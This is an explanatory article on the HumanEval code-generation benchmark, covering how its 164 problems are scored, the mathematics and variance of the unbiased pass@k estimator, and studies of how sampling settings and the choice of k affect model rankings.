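# The limits of HumanEval as a coding benchmark: 164 problems, short functions and the pass@k estimator

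## What HumanEval is and how a model is scored on it

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming problems for measuring how well language models write code. OpenAI released it in 2021 with Codex, a language model it had trained further on public source code. Each problem asks for one short function. The model receives the function's first line and an English description, writes the rest, and earns credit if the function returns the right outputs on a handful of test inputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced the benchmark and popularised its score, pass@k.

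HumanEval and pass@k both came into wide use. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls pass@k a classic metric. Papers such as *Advantage Matching* (2026) still list HumanEval among their code benchmarks, although *humaneval benchmark*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu, describes it as saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close together near the top that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them.

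### Running the code instead of comparing the text

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, the program supplied with the problem. Exact match counts the outputs that are identical to the reference. BLEU, a score from machine translation, gives partial credit for shared runs of tokens (words, symbols and word fragments). Both work poorly on code because many different programs compute the same thing. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a study of turning pseudocode into C++, gives the example of `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`. They do the same job when `b` is either true or false, but exact match marks one wrong if the other is the reference.

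BLEU can also give a high score to a broken program. Changing `<` to `<=` can break a program, but it barely changes the text, so the score stays high. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) reports that 3.1% of its system's translations from C++ to Java matched the reference text exactly, while 60.9% gave the same outputs as the reference on the test inputs. Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores against the reference solutions for Codex's correct and incorrect programs on four randomly chosen problems, and the two groups overlapped substantially. Four problems is a small sample, but the reason for the overlap isn't specific to them.

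They therefore graded programs by functional correctness, counting a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. Each test calls the function on some input and checks what it returns. They argued mainly that programmers judge code this way themselves. Some even write the tests before the code, a practice called test-driven development.

This makes the score depend on the quality of the tests, since a program can pass seven tests and still fail on an input they don't cover. Chen and colleagues knew of this risk and cited earlier work on automatic bug repair, in which most of the proposed fixes passed weak tests by deleting the functionality that failed.

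Problem sets with unit tests already existed, but a model might do well on them by recalling published solutions. Codex's training data, 159 gigabytes of Python (after filtering) from 54 million public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, included solutions to published exercises. Chen and colleagues pointed to more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, a source for APPS, another new benchmark at the time. To avoid this problem, OpenAI's engineers and researchers wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand.

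### One problem from prompt to verdict

HumanEval/42 is among the easiest problems in OpenAI's published dataset. It opens with a signature, `def incr_list(l: list):`, which gives the function's name and its input, a list. The next part is the docstring, a plain-language description at the top of a Python function: "Return list with elements incremented by 1." Two examples follow, and the first turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`.

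The prompt is a function's signature and docstring. Codex continued the text from there. Chat models need a message to answer, so *Match the Canvas, Not Just the Answer* (2026) sends the prompt as a single user message, with no added instruction or solved examples.

The model then generates the body of the function, and each generated program is called a sample. One of Codex's samples was `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Codex would have kept writing more functions after this line, so Chen and colleagues cut its output where a new line began with `def`, `class` or one of a few other markers. The reference solution, `return [(e + 1) for e in l]`, differs from Codex's only in a variable name and a pair of parentheses, which is enough to fail an exact match.

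The sample then has to be run, which is risky because unknown code might alter files or send data over the network. Chen and colleagues used a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host machine and blocks all network connections except those the experiment needs. In OpenAI's public scoring program, *human-eval*, the line that executes the code is disabled by default so that users see a warning before enabling it.

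`incr_list` has three unit tests, compared with an average of 7.7 per problem across the benchmark. The function must return an empty list when given one, return `[4, 3, 2]` when given `[3, 2, 1]`, and add one to each number in a list of nine. Codex's function gets all three right, so the sample passes. There is no partial credit, so a single wrong output would have made it fail. The scoring program labels every sample "passed", "failed" or "timed out".

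The all-or-nothing rule matters more in HumanEval/12, `longest`, where the function must return the longest string in a list, the first such string if there is a tie, and `None` if the list is empty. Chen and colleagues printed eight Codex samples for this problem, three of them correct. One of the failures sorts the strings by length and takes the last, which picks the wrong string in a tie. Another looks up the greatest length before checking whether the list is empty, so it crashes on an empty list. Either program would look correct if tested on only a few ordinary lists.

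### How far the problems differ

The 164 problems vary widely in difficulty. One asks for the sum of two numbers, another for a root of a polynomial. To illustrate the range, Chen and colleagues gave three problems, each with the probability that one sample from Codex-12B, the version with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), passes the tests.

The probability was 0.9 for `incr_list` and 0.17 for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The second task takes one line of Python, but the model has to keep the two conditions apart and count positions from zero. The docstring shows only through its examples that counting starts at zero. For instance, `[5, 8, 7, 1]` must give 12, which is 5 plus 7.

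Codex solved the third problem, `decode_cyclic`, once in 200 tries, a pass rate of 0.005. The prompt contains a complete function that scrambles a string by cutting it into groups of three characters and moving the first character of each full group to the end. The model must write the function that undoes this. Codex's successful sample moved the last character of each group back to the front. The dataset's reference solution instead scrambles the string twice more, which works because three rotations of a three-character group restore its original order. The two programs have almost no text in common, but both pass because the tests only scramble 100 random strings and check that the function restores each one.

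With a spread like this, a model can average 30% by nearly always solving one group of problems and nearly always failing a larger group, so the score does not mean that it has a 30% chance on each problem.

### Samples, temperature and pass@k

Scoring involves probabilities because language models usually choose each token at random, picking more likely tokens more often. The temperature setting controls how much the samples for a problem vary, with higher temperatures producing more variation. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the model in effect has one answer per problem.

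Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt works. The score rises with k, sometimes sharply. If the 0.005 pass rate for `decode_cyclic` is exact, 100 independent attempts have about a 39% chance of including a correct one.

Chen and colleagues traced the idea of pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, whose "success rate at B" was the share of programs that their system got right within B attempts at compiling and running. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, counted how many passed, and estimated pass@k from that count. This comes to 32,800 programs per model, which took about 16 minutes to test in the example run that OpenAI includes with its scoring program.

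The best sampling temperature depends on k. For a mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found 0.2 best for pass@1 and 0.8 best for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied samples, which helps when only one of 100 has to pass. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ because of the sampling settings alone.

Pass@100 also relies on having a way to pick out a working program from the 100 samples. HumanEval uses its tests for this, but someone using an autocomplete tool has no tests to run and wants one suggestion.

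### The first results, in 2021

With one sample per problem, Codex-12B solved 28.8% of HumanEval, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of the time, solved none. GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4% according to the abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper and 11.6% according to its results table. For Codex-12B with 100 samples per problem, the abstract gives 70.2% and the table gives 72.3%. The figures below come from the table.

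| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-12B | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-300M | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| Tabnine (largest free model) | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |

Training on code affected scores more than model size did. Codex-300M scored slightly higher than GPT-J, which has 20 times as many parameters. GPT-J and GPT-Neo beat GPT models of similar size, which scored near zero, probably because they were trained on a text collection that was 8% GitHub code.

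Chen and colleagues also raised the score by training a variant, Codex-S, on standalone functions in the same format as HumanEval problems. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each, and 77.5% when at least one of 100 samples had to be correct. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 without using the tests, by taking the sample with the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. The gap between 77.5% and 44.5% shows roughly how much using the tests to choose a sample raises the score.

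### What the authors claimed for it

Chen and colleagues made modest claims for HumanEval. They presented it as a measure of how well a model writes standalone Python functions from docstrings. The problems test language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics. Chen and colleagues compared some of them to simple software interview questions. They expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computer science course to solve more of the problems than Codex-12B did. They also wrote that coding involves much more than this task, such as finding and fixing bugs.

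Other experiments in the same work showed that Codex's score depended heavily on the choice of problems. With one sample per problem, Codex-12B solved about 4% of the introductory problems in APPS, which mostly ask for whole programs that read input and print output, and 0.14% of the interview-level ones. Another experiment used artificial docstrings that chained simple string operations, such as converting to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. Although a person who can program two such steps can generally program five, a good score on short docstrings was little evidence that Codex could handle long ones.

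Writing the HumanEval problems by hand ruled out direct copying from existing sources, but Chen and colleagues noted that it did not guarantee novelty. Several problems are stock exercises that programmers have solved in public many times, such as testing whether a number is prime, finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and computing the Fibonacci sequence. Any protection from writing the problems by hand was also temporary. OpenAI acknowledges in its Hugging Face dataset card that later training data will probably include the problems because they are now on GitHub.

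A HumanEval score can therefore mislead in several unrelated ways, and evidence about one is little help in judging the others. The estimate of pass@k may be unsound, and 164 problems may be too few to tell two models apart. The tests may be wrong, or too few to catch a faulty program. The model may have seen the problems in training. Even a perfectly measured score would not show how well short, self-contained functions represent programming.

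## The mathematics of the pass@k estimator

Suppose each sample for a problem passes the tests with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the problem's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because p is unknown, an evaluator must estimate pass@k from a finite batch of samples. One natural estimate is very noisy, and another is too low on average.

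### From k samples to n samples

Kulal and colleagues used the most direct method, which records 1 for a problem if any of its k samples passes and 0 otherwise, then averages over the problems. The chance of recording a 1 is the problem's pass@k, so the method is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly calls it biased. However, the estimates are noisy. If a problem's pass@100 is 0.5, the method uses 100 samples to produce either a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, so the estimate for that problem is always off by 0.5.

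Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples, with n at least as large as k, counted the c samples that passed, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem before averaging. C(n, k), read "n choose k", is the number of ways to pick k items from n when order doesn't matter. The denominator counts all the groups of k samples that one could pick from the n. The numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. The formula therefore gives the share of groups with at least one success, as if the evaluator had run Kulal and colleagues' experiment on every possible group and averaged the results.

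If a model generates five samples for a problem and two pass, the samples can be paired in ten ways. Three of these pairs contain only failed samples, so the other seven contain at least one success, and the pass@2 estimate is 0.70.

One batch of n samples gives an estimate of pass@k for every k up to n. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of samples that pass, so none of the complications below affect pass@1 estimates. When n = k, there is only one group of k samples, and the formula reduces to Kulal and colleagues' method.

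### Why the estimate is right on average

In their appendix, Chen and colleagues begin the proof with the fact that c, the number of passes among n samples, follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of exactly i passes is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). They then calculate the expected share of groups of k samples that contain only failures.

1. Weight the share for each possible count i by the probability of that count, and add up: Σ [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). The sum runs from i = 0 to n − k, because with more passes than that there are fewer than k failures and no all-failure group exists.
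2. Replace C(n, i) · C(n−i, k) with C(n, k) · C(n−k, i). Both products count the ways to pick i samples as the passes and k others as the group of failures. The left side picks the passes first and the right side picks the group first.
3. C(n, k) now cancels, which leaves Σ C(n−k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). Take the factor (1 − p)^k outside the sum.
4. What remains inside is the sum of all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which is 1.

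The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore (1 − p)^k, and one minus that is pass@k.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to maximise pass@k, gives a shorter proof. Any one group of k samples is a fair run of the k-sample experiment, so its expected result is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages the results of all such groups, so it has the same expectation, even though the groups overlap and their results are correlated.

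Both proofs require the n samples to be independent draws from the same model with the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists a second assumption, that n is reasonably large relative to k, but this affects only how noisy the estimate is. The paper also describes a misuse in which evaluators take n to be the number of test cases for one submission. A program that passes six of its eight tests would then have n = 8 and c = 6, and the formula would give it a pass@3 of 100% even though it is incorrect.

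### Why the simpler formula comes out too low

Substituting c/n for p in the definition gives the plug-in estimator 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With two passes in five samples and k = 2, it gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 instead of 0.70.

The plug-in value corresponds to drawing k samples from the batch with replacement. Of the 25 possible ordered pairs, 9 contain only failures. But five of the 25 pair a sample with itself, and drawing a failed sample again cannot produce a success. Excluding those five leaves 20 pairs, of which 6 contain only failures, so the estimate is again 0.70.

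An unbiased estimator has to be right on average over all the counts that could have come up, so it can give 0.70 for two passes in five even though the true pass@2 would be 0.64 if p were 0.4. Two passes in five don't establish that p is 0.4. The table lists the possible counts for a problem where p is in fact 0.4.

| Passing samples out of 5 | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
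|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.640 | 0.592 |

Jensen's inequality shows that this shortfall occurs beyond this example. For k of 2 or more, (1 − x)^k curves upwards, so its average over varying values of x is higher than its value at the average x. The average of (1 − c/n)^k is therefore higher than (1 − p)^k unless p is exactly 0 or 1. On average, then, the plug-in estimator overstates the chance that all k samples fail and understates pass@k. For k = 2 the gap equals the variance of c/n, which is p(1 − p)/n, or 0.048 here.

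Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in estimator still underestimates pass@k even when n is more than five times k. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also show this bias, and they show none in Chen and colleagues' estimator. With 50 passes in 200 samples and k = 10, the two estimates barely differ: the plug-in value is 0.944 and the unbiased one is 0.948. The difference is larger for `decode_cyclic`, a problem that Codex solved once in 200 tries. Half of all groups of 100 samples contain the one success, so the unbiased estimate of pass@100 is 0.50, while the plug-in estimate is 0.39. If the true pass rate is 0.005, about 37% of such experiments produce no success and an estimate of 0. Higher estimates in the other experiments offset these zeros, so the unbiased estimates average 0.39, the true pass@100. The plug-in estimates average only 0.33.

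The bias also makes comparisons unfair. It shrinks as n grows, so a team that used the plug-in formula could raise its model's score just by drawing more samples.

On a single problem, the plug-in estimator can be more accurate than the unbiased one because it varies less. In the example with five samples, its root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that includes both bias and noise) is 0.266, against 0.274 for the unbiased estimator. But a benchmark averages over many problems, which reduces the chance errors without reducing the bias. Over 164 problems like this one, the root-mean-square error falls to 0.021 for the unbiased estimator and 0.052 for the plug-in estimator.

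### Calculating it without overflow

With n = 200 and k = 100, C(n, k) is about 9 × 10^58, which is too large for a signed 64-bit integer, whose limit is about 9 × 10^18. A 64-bit floating-point number can reach about 10^308, which is enough for C(n, k), but a program that computes it from factorials needs 200!, which has 375 digits. Python's integers have no upper limit, so exact arithmetic would work, but numerical libraries such as NumPy use numbers of fixed size.

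The ratio itself is harmless, since it always lies between 0 and 1. Most of the factors in the two factorial expressions cancel, and what is left is a product of c terms:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n−c+1)) × (1 − k/(n−c+2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

For n = 5, c = 2 and k = 2, the product is (1 − 2/4) × (1 − 2/5) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, as before. Chen and colleagues published a short NumPy script that evaluates the product term by term. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of hardware-design tasks, includes a similar function. It first checks whether n − c is less than k and, if so, returns 1, because there are too few failures to fill a group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds logarithms instead of multiplying, and that version needs the check to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

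### How much the estimate varies

The noise in the estimate depends on how much the groups overlap. Each sample fails with probability f = 1 − p. The estimate is 1 minus the share of groups in which every sample fails, so it has the same variance as that share. The share is the average of one value per group, which is 1 if every sample in the group fails and 0 otherwise. Its variance is therefore the average covariance over all ordered pairs of these values, including each value paired with itself.

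Pick two groups of k samples independently at random from the same n, and suppose that they have r samples in common. Together they contain 2k − r different samples, so the chance that both groups contain only failures is f^(2k−r). If the groups were independent, the chance would be f^(2k). The covariance is the difference between the two, and it is zero when r = 0. The chance of an overlap of exactly r is C(k, r) · C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k), known as the hypergeometric distribution. Putting these together gives

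variance = Σ [C(k, r) · C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k)] · [f^(2k−r) − f^(2k)], summed from r = 1 to k,

where impossible overlaps count as zero.

In the example with n = 5, k = 2 and p = 0.4, two random pairs share exactly one sample with probability 0.6 and both samples with probability 0.1. The variance is therefore 0.6 × (0.6³ − 0.6⁴) + 0.1 × (0.6² − 0.6⁴) = 0.07488, which matches the variance calculated directly from the six rows of the earlier table.

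Two groups share k²/n samples on average, as *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes in a proof that uses the same argument. As n falls towards k, the groups become more alike, so averaging over them reduces the chance error less. The next table shows this for k = 10 and a problem with a true pass@10 of 0.5 (p is about 0.067). The last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, for an average over 164 such problems.

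| n | Average overlap | Standard error, one problem | Standard error, 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 0.32 | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.7 points |

In the first row n equals k, so the estimator scores each problem 1 if any sample passes and 0 otherwise. These errors come only from random sampling on a fixed set of problems and don't include the uncertainty from having just 164 problems.

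Published accounts disagree about whether such a formula exists. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) states that pass@k "lacks closed-form expressions for variance" and that evaluators must rely on bootstrapping, which means recomputing the score on many random resamples of the data. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) mentions a complex exact expression but derives only an approximation for large n, k² p (1 − p)^(2k−1) / n. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the exact variance both as a direct sum over the possible values of c and as the overlap formula. It writes out the overlap formula for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, but the formula also applies to pass@k if one swaps success and failure.

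The check above confirms that Milletarì and Kundu are right. Their overlap formula is a special case of a result that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. A computer evaluates the sum of k terms at once, so no bootstrap is necessary, though one could dispute whether such a sum counts as closed-form. The approximation from Wang and colleagues is close to the r = 1 term when n is large, so it leaves out most of the effect of heavy overlap. For the problem in the table, it gives a standard error of 0.095 at n = 200, which is correct to about three decimals, but 0.42 instead of 0.50 at n = 10. Hariri and colleagues are right that pass@k becomes especially noisy as k approaches the number of samples.

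Their complaint about uncertainty is also partly justified in practice, because the exact formula contains the unknown p. Milletarì and Kundu substitute c/n for p, and warn that this gives a standard error of zero whenever all the samples fail or all pass. If a model fails on all 20 samples, for example, the estimated standard error is zero, even though 20 failures are only weak evidence that the model can never solve the problem.

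### How many samples to draw

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, suggest setting n to between two and four times k. They were testing ways of generating text with diffusion language models, which fill in tokens in no fixed order, and it was impractical to generate hundreds of samples per problem. To calculate a 95% margin of error, they found the value of p that makes the variance largest and assumed that every problem in the benchmark had that value. For HumanEval the margin was ±5.0 points with n = 32 and k = 16, and ±3.4 points with n = 128 and k = 32. The overlap formula reproduces both figures.

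The worst-case margin of five points is about eight HumanEval problems. Real margins are smaller, since many problems have a p close to 0 or 1, where the estimate hardly varies. The advice reflects a judgement about how much noise is tolerable, as the quality of the estimate does not change abruptly at n = 2k. In Fang and colleagues' results for LLaDA-8B, with n = 32, their method scored 69.5% on HumanEval at the larger k and the next best scored 67.0%, a gap of half the worst-case margin on either score. Establishing a difference of that size requires more samples than the rule suggests, or a much smaller k.

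### Why k cannot exceed n

An evaluator with 20 samples per problem might still want to know pass@100. No unbiased estimator can provide it, however ingenious the formula. Whatever number g(c) the evaluator decides to report for each count c, its expected value is

Σ g(c) · C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), summed from c = 0 to n.

The expected value of any estimator computed from n samples is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. An unbiased estimator would need the two to agree for every p between 0 and 1, and polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical. So no unbiased estimator exists when k is greater than n. With one sample and k = 2, for instance, the expected value of any estimator is a straight line in p, while the target is the curve 2p − p². *Pass@K Policy Optimization* states the general result as a corollary.

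The same argument gives a stronger reason to draw at least 2k samples. When n is below 2k, the pass@k estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is a polynomial of degree 2k in p, so no unbiased estimate of that variance exists.

Estimating pass@k for k greater than n therefore requires an extra assumption. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues assume that the success probabilities of a benchmark's problems come from a common distribution. They estimate that distribution from all the problems together, then combine it with the few samples on each problem. The resulting estimate can be more useful than a noisy unbiased one, but its accuracy depends on how well the assumed distribution fits.

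### What the average over problems hides

The benchmark score is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over 164 problems, each with its own p, so for k > 1 it can't be calculated from the average p alone. Codex-12B's mean success rate on HumanEval was 28.8%. If it had had that rate on every problem, its pass@10 would have been 1 − 0.712^10, or about 97%. Chen and colleagues measured 46.8%, which would correspond to a uniform success rate of only about 6%.

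Jensen's inequality applies again, this time because true success rates differ between problems. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, so its average over problems with different p is lower than its value at the average p. Chen and colleagues' three example problems show how large the effect is.

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `incr_list` | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
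| Sum of odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| `decode_cyclic` | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |
| One problem with p = 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

Most of the rise in the average from k = 1 to k = 10 comes from the middle problem, and most of the rise from 10 to 100 comes from the hardest. Pass@100 therefore mostly measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally, and it barely distinguishes a success rate of 0.17 from one of 0.9. Pass@k adds information to pass@1 only because problems differ in difficulty. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that on a benchmark with a single problem, pass@1 would determine pass@k.

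Evaluators have to apply the formula to each problem separately and then average the results. Milletarì and Kundu note that applying it to a pooled success rate generally estimates a different quantity. For Codex-12B, pooling would have raised pass@10 from 46.8% to roughly 97%.

The spread in difficulty also helps explain why the best temperature rises with k. Suppose a higher temperature lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2 on an easy problem and raises it from 0.005 to 0.02 on a hard one. Average pass@1 across the two problems falls sharply. Pass@100 stays at almost 100% on the easy problem and rises from 39% to 87% on the hard one. For Codex-S, Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. Temperature 0 is greedy decoding, so p is either 0 or 1 and extra attempts add nothing. A pass@1 and a pass@100 measured at different temperatures therefore don't lie on one curve, because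 each temperature gives the problems different success rates.

### What unbiasedness does not cover

The proof concerns the chance that samples from a particular model, with a particular prompt and temperature, pass a particular set of tests, whether or not those tests are right. If the tests accept a faulty program, it counts towards c, and drawing more samples does not correct the error. Similarly, if the problems or close variants are in the model's training data (contamination), p may be high because the model has memorised the solution, and the formula correctly estimates that high p. The proof also does not cover the choice of problems. The average over HumanEval's 164 problems is an unbiased estimate of success on those problems, but they are not a random sample of the work programmers do. Milletarì and Kundu likewise argue that repeating attempts on a benchmark for AI agents cannot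 correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

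## Studies of pass@k as a way to compare models

Even with a sound estimator, the evaluator must choose the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples and k. Two teams that choose differently can publish different scores for the same model, even if both apply the formula correctly. The choice of k can also reverse the ranking of two models, because pass@1 and pass@100 measure different things.

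### Conflicting scores for one model

The best temperature rises with k, so Chen and colleagues tuned it for each k when they tested Codex. They used a coarser search for other models, reporting the best scores from three temperatures for GPT-Neo and from two for GPT-J. On the APPS problems they used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, and noted that a lower one could have improved pass@1.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports a headline pass@1 score of 37.7% for the largest Codex-S, but a later table gives 32.2% for the same model in a comparison at temperature 0.8. The difference is probably due to temperature, since the text gives 0 as the setting for Codex-S's pass@1. However, the caption of the chart that shows 37.7% gives a temperature of 0.8 for all samples.

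The number of samples per problem also varies. Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) point out in *PythonSaga*, a benchmark of 185 Python problems, that StarCoder's developers drew 200 samples per problem from open models but only 20 from models behind an API. With the unbiased estimator, the number of samples affects only the noise in the score. If every HumanEval problem had a success rate of 0.5, sampling would give pass@1 a standard error of 0.9 points with 20 samples per problem and 0.3 points with 200. Greedy decoding removes this noise, but it scores one particular answer to each problem instead of the average success rate, and papers report both numbers as pass@1.

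Zheng, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code*, gathered HumanEval scores from other papers and found several conflicts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1.3B | 8.9% or 11.1% | 16.7% or 16.1% | 25.6% or 24.2% |
| CodeGen-Multi-16.1B | 19.2% or 18.3% | 34.6% or 32.1% | 55.2% or 50.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% or 68.9% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 67% or 82% | – | – |

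The second set of InCoder scores is higher at k = 1 and lower at k = 10 and k = 100. A lower temperature would produce this pattern, but the survey doesn't give the settings. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the lower scores come from OpenAI and the higher ones from a paper by Shen and colleagues. The survey doesn't explain these gaps either. They could be due to different prompts or to a later version of the model under the same name.

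The survey concludes that specialised code models such as CodeFuse-CodeLlama-34B had overtaken GPT-4 at generating code, but this depends on which of the two GPT-4 scores is used. CodeFuse scored 74.4%, which is above GPT-4's 67% but below its 82%.

Prompt format alone can move a score by several points. Zheng and colleagues reproduce results from Shirafuji and colleagues, who gave each model 40 programming questions (not from HumanEval) in five formats and had it write 100 programs for each. Codex's average success rate ranged from 30.9% with raw HTML to 39.9% with Markdown. ChatGPT's stayed between 88.6% and 90.1%, so the stronger model was much less sensitive to format.

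The survey's pass@1 column also mixes models with systems built around them. LATS, a search method that runs on GPT-4, has a pass@1 of 94.4%. It submits one final program per problem but can call the model many times first.

### Who picks the working program

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that uses the unit tests to pick the best of k samples. With 100 Codex-S samples per problem, the oracle solved 77.5% of the problems, while picking the sample with the highest mean token log-probability solved 44.5%. If the right baseline is the 32.2% solved with a single sample at temperature 0.8, picking by log-probability gained about 12 percentage points and picking by the tests gained about 45.

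The other selectors tested did worse than mean log-probability. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them was sometimes slightly worse than picking at random, perhaps because every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short programs. Another selector used a model trained to write docstrings from code, and chose the sample from which this model was most likely to recover the original docstring. This did better than picking at random.

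A few tests can mostly replace the oracle in picking out correct samples. APPS problems come with three worked examples, so Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per problem from Codex-12B, kept those that passed the three examples, and measured how often one of the remaining programs passed the full tests.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
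| One sample that passes the examples | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| Oracle with 1,000 samples | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

The examples recovered more than 90% of the oracle's score on the introductory and competition problems, and about 70% on the interview problems.

Pass@k is a reasonable guide to a model's usefulness in practice when the user already has good tests, has the compute to run k programs, and loses nothing when one fails. A programmer who writes the tests first meets these conditions. For people who use autocomplete or must read each candidate to judge it, pass@1 is closer to what they will experience, and a high pass@k mainly shows how much they could gain from a better way to choose among candidates.

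### How many trials a stable ranking needs

Hariri and colleagues tested how many trials different scores need to rank models correctly. They began with a simulation, because the true ranking of real models is unknown. Each of 11 simulated models was a set of 30 biased coins, one per question, and the models' average success rates ranged from 23% to 73%. They simulated up to 80 trials per question, compared the ranking after each trial with the true one, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average accuracy agreed with the true ranking after fewer trials than pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8 did, although all of them eventually reached the same ranking.

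Putting models with similar success rates in the right order took a lot of data. Two of the simulated models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials, or 2,400 answers per model, average accuracy ranked them correctly only 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 trials.

The study ran 11 language models 80 times on each of four mathematics contests, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. It then resampled the trials to find how many were needed before the ranking matched the final one and stopped changing. On HMMT, this took a mean of 44 trials when models were ranked by average accuracy and about 70 when they were ranked by the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO, it took 27 and about 49. On AIME 2025, even the ranking by average accuracy didn't settle reliably within 80 trials. With 20 models instead of 11, none of the four contests gave a stable ranking.

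The test on real data favours average accuracy because its reference ranking is based on average accuracy over all 80 trials. Pass@8 can produce a different ranking for a reason other than noise. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model leads on pass@1, 50% to 40%, but the second leads on pass@8, 98% to 50%, and more data would not change this. In the simulation, all the scores eventually gave the same ranking, so the slower convergence of pass@k there is better evidence that it is noisy.

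Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate, Bayes@N, where N is the number of trials. In its basic form, it starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any trials. If a model passes c of n trials on a problem, the estimated success rate is then (c + 1)/(n + 2). Averaging over the problems gives

(n × average accuracy + 1)/(n + 2).

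When n is the same for every model, this Bayesian estimate increases linearly with average accuracy, so the two always rank models identically. The faster convergence therefore comes from using average accuracy, which is pass@1, and not from the Bayesian part. The rankings can differ if n varies between models. A model with 60% accuracy over 10 trials scores 0.583, which ranks below the 0.588 of a model with 59% accuracy over 100 trials.

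The Bayesian method adds a usable measure of uncertainty. When a model fails all 20 trials of a problem, Bayes@N estimates a success rate of 4.5% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, instead of a standard error of zero. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when the models' intervals overlap. Their rule left only 11 distinct ranks among 20 models on AIME 2025.

The uniform prior pulls every estimate towards 50%, which is a problem when n is small. A model that solves 90% of problems with one sample each would get a Bayes@N of 63%, which is fine for ranking but misleading as a score. Evaluators can instead use results from an earlier version of the model as the prior. In another simulation, this improved rankings when there were few new trials, but giving the old results too much weight made later rankings worse.

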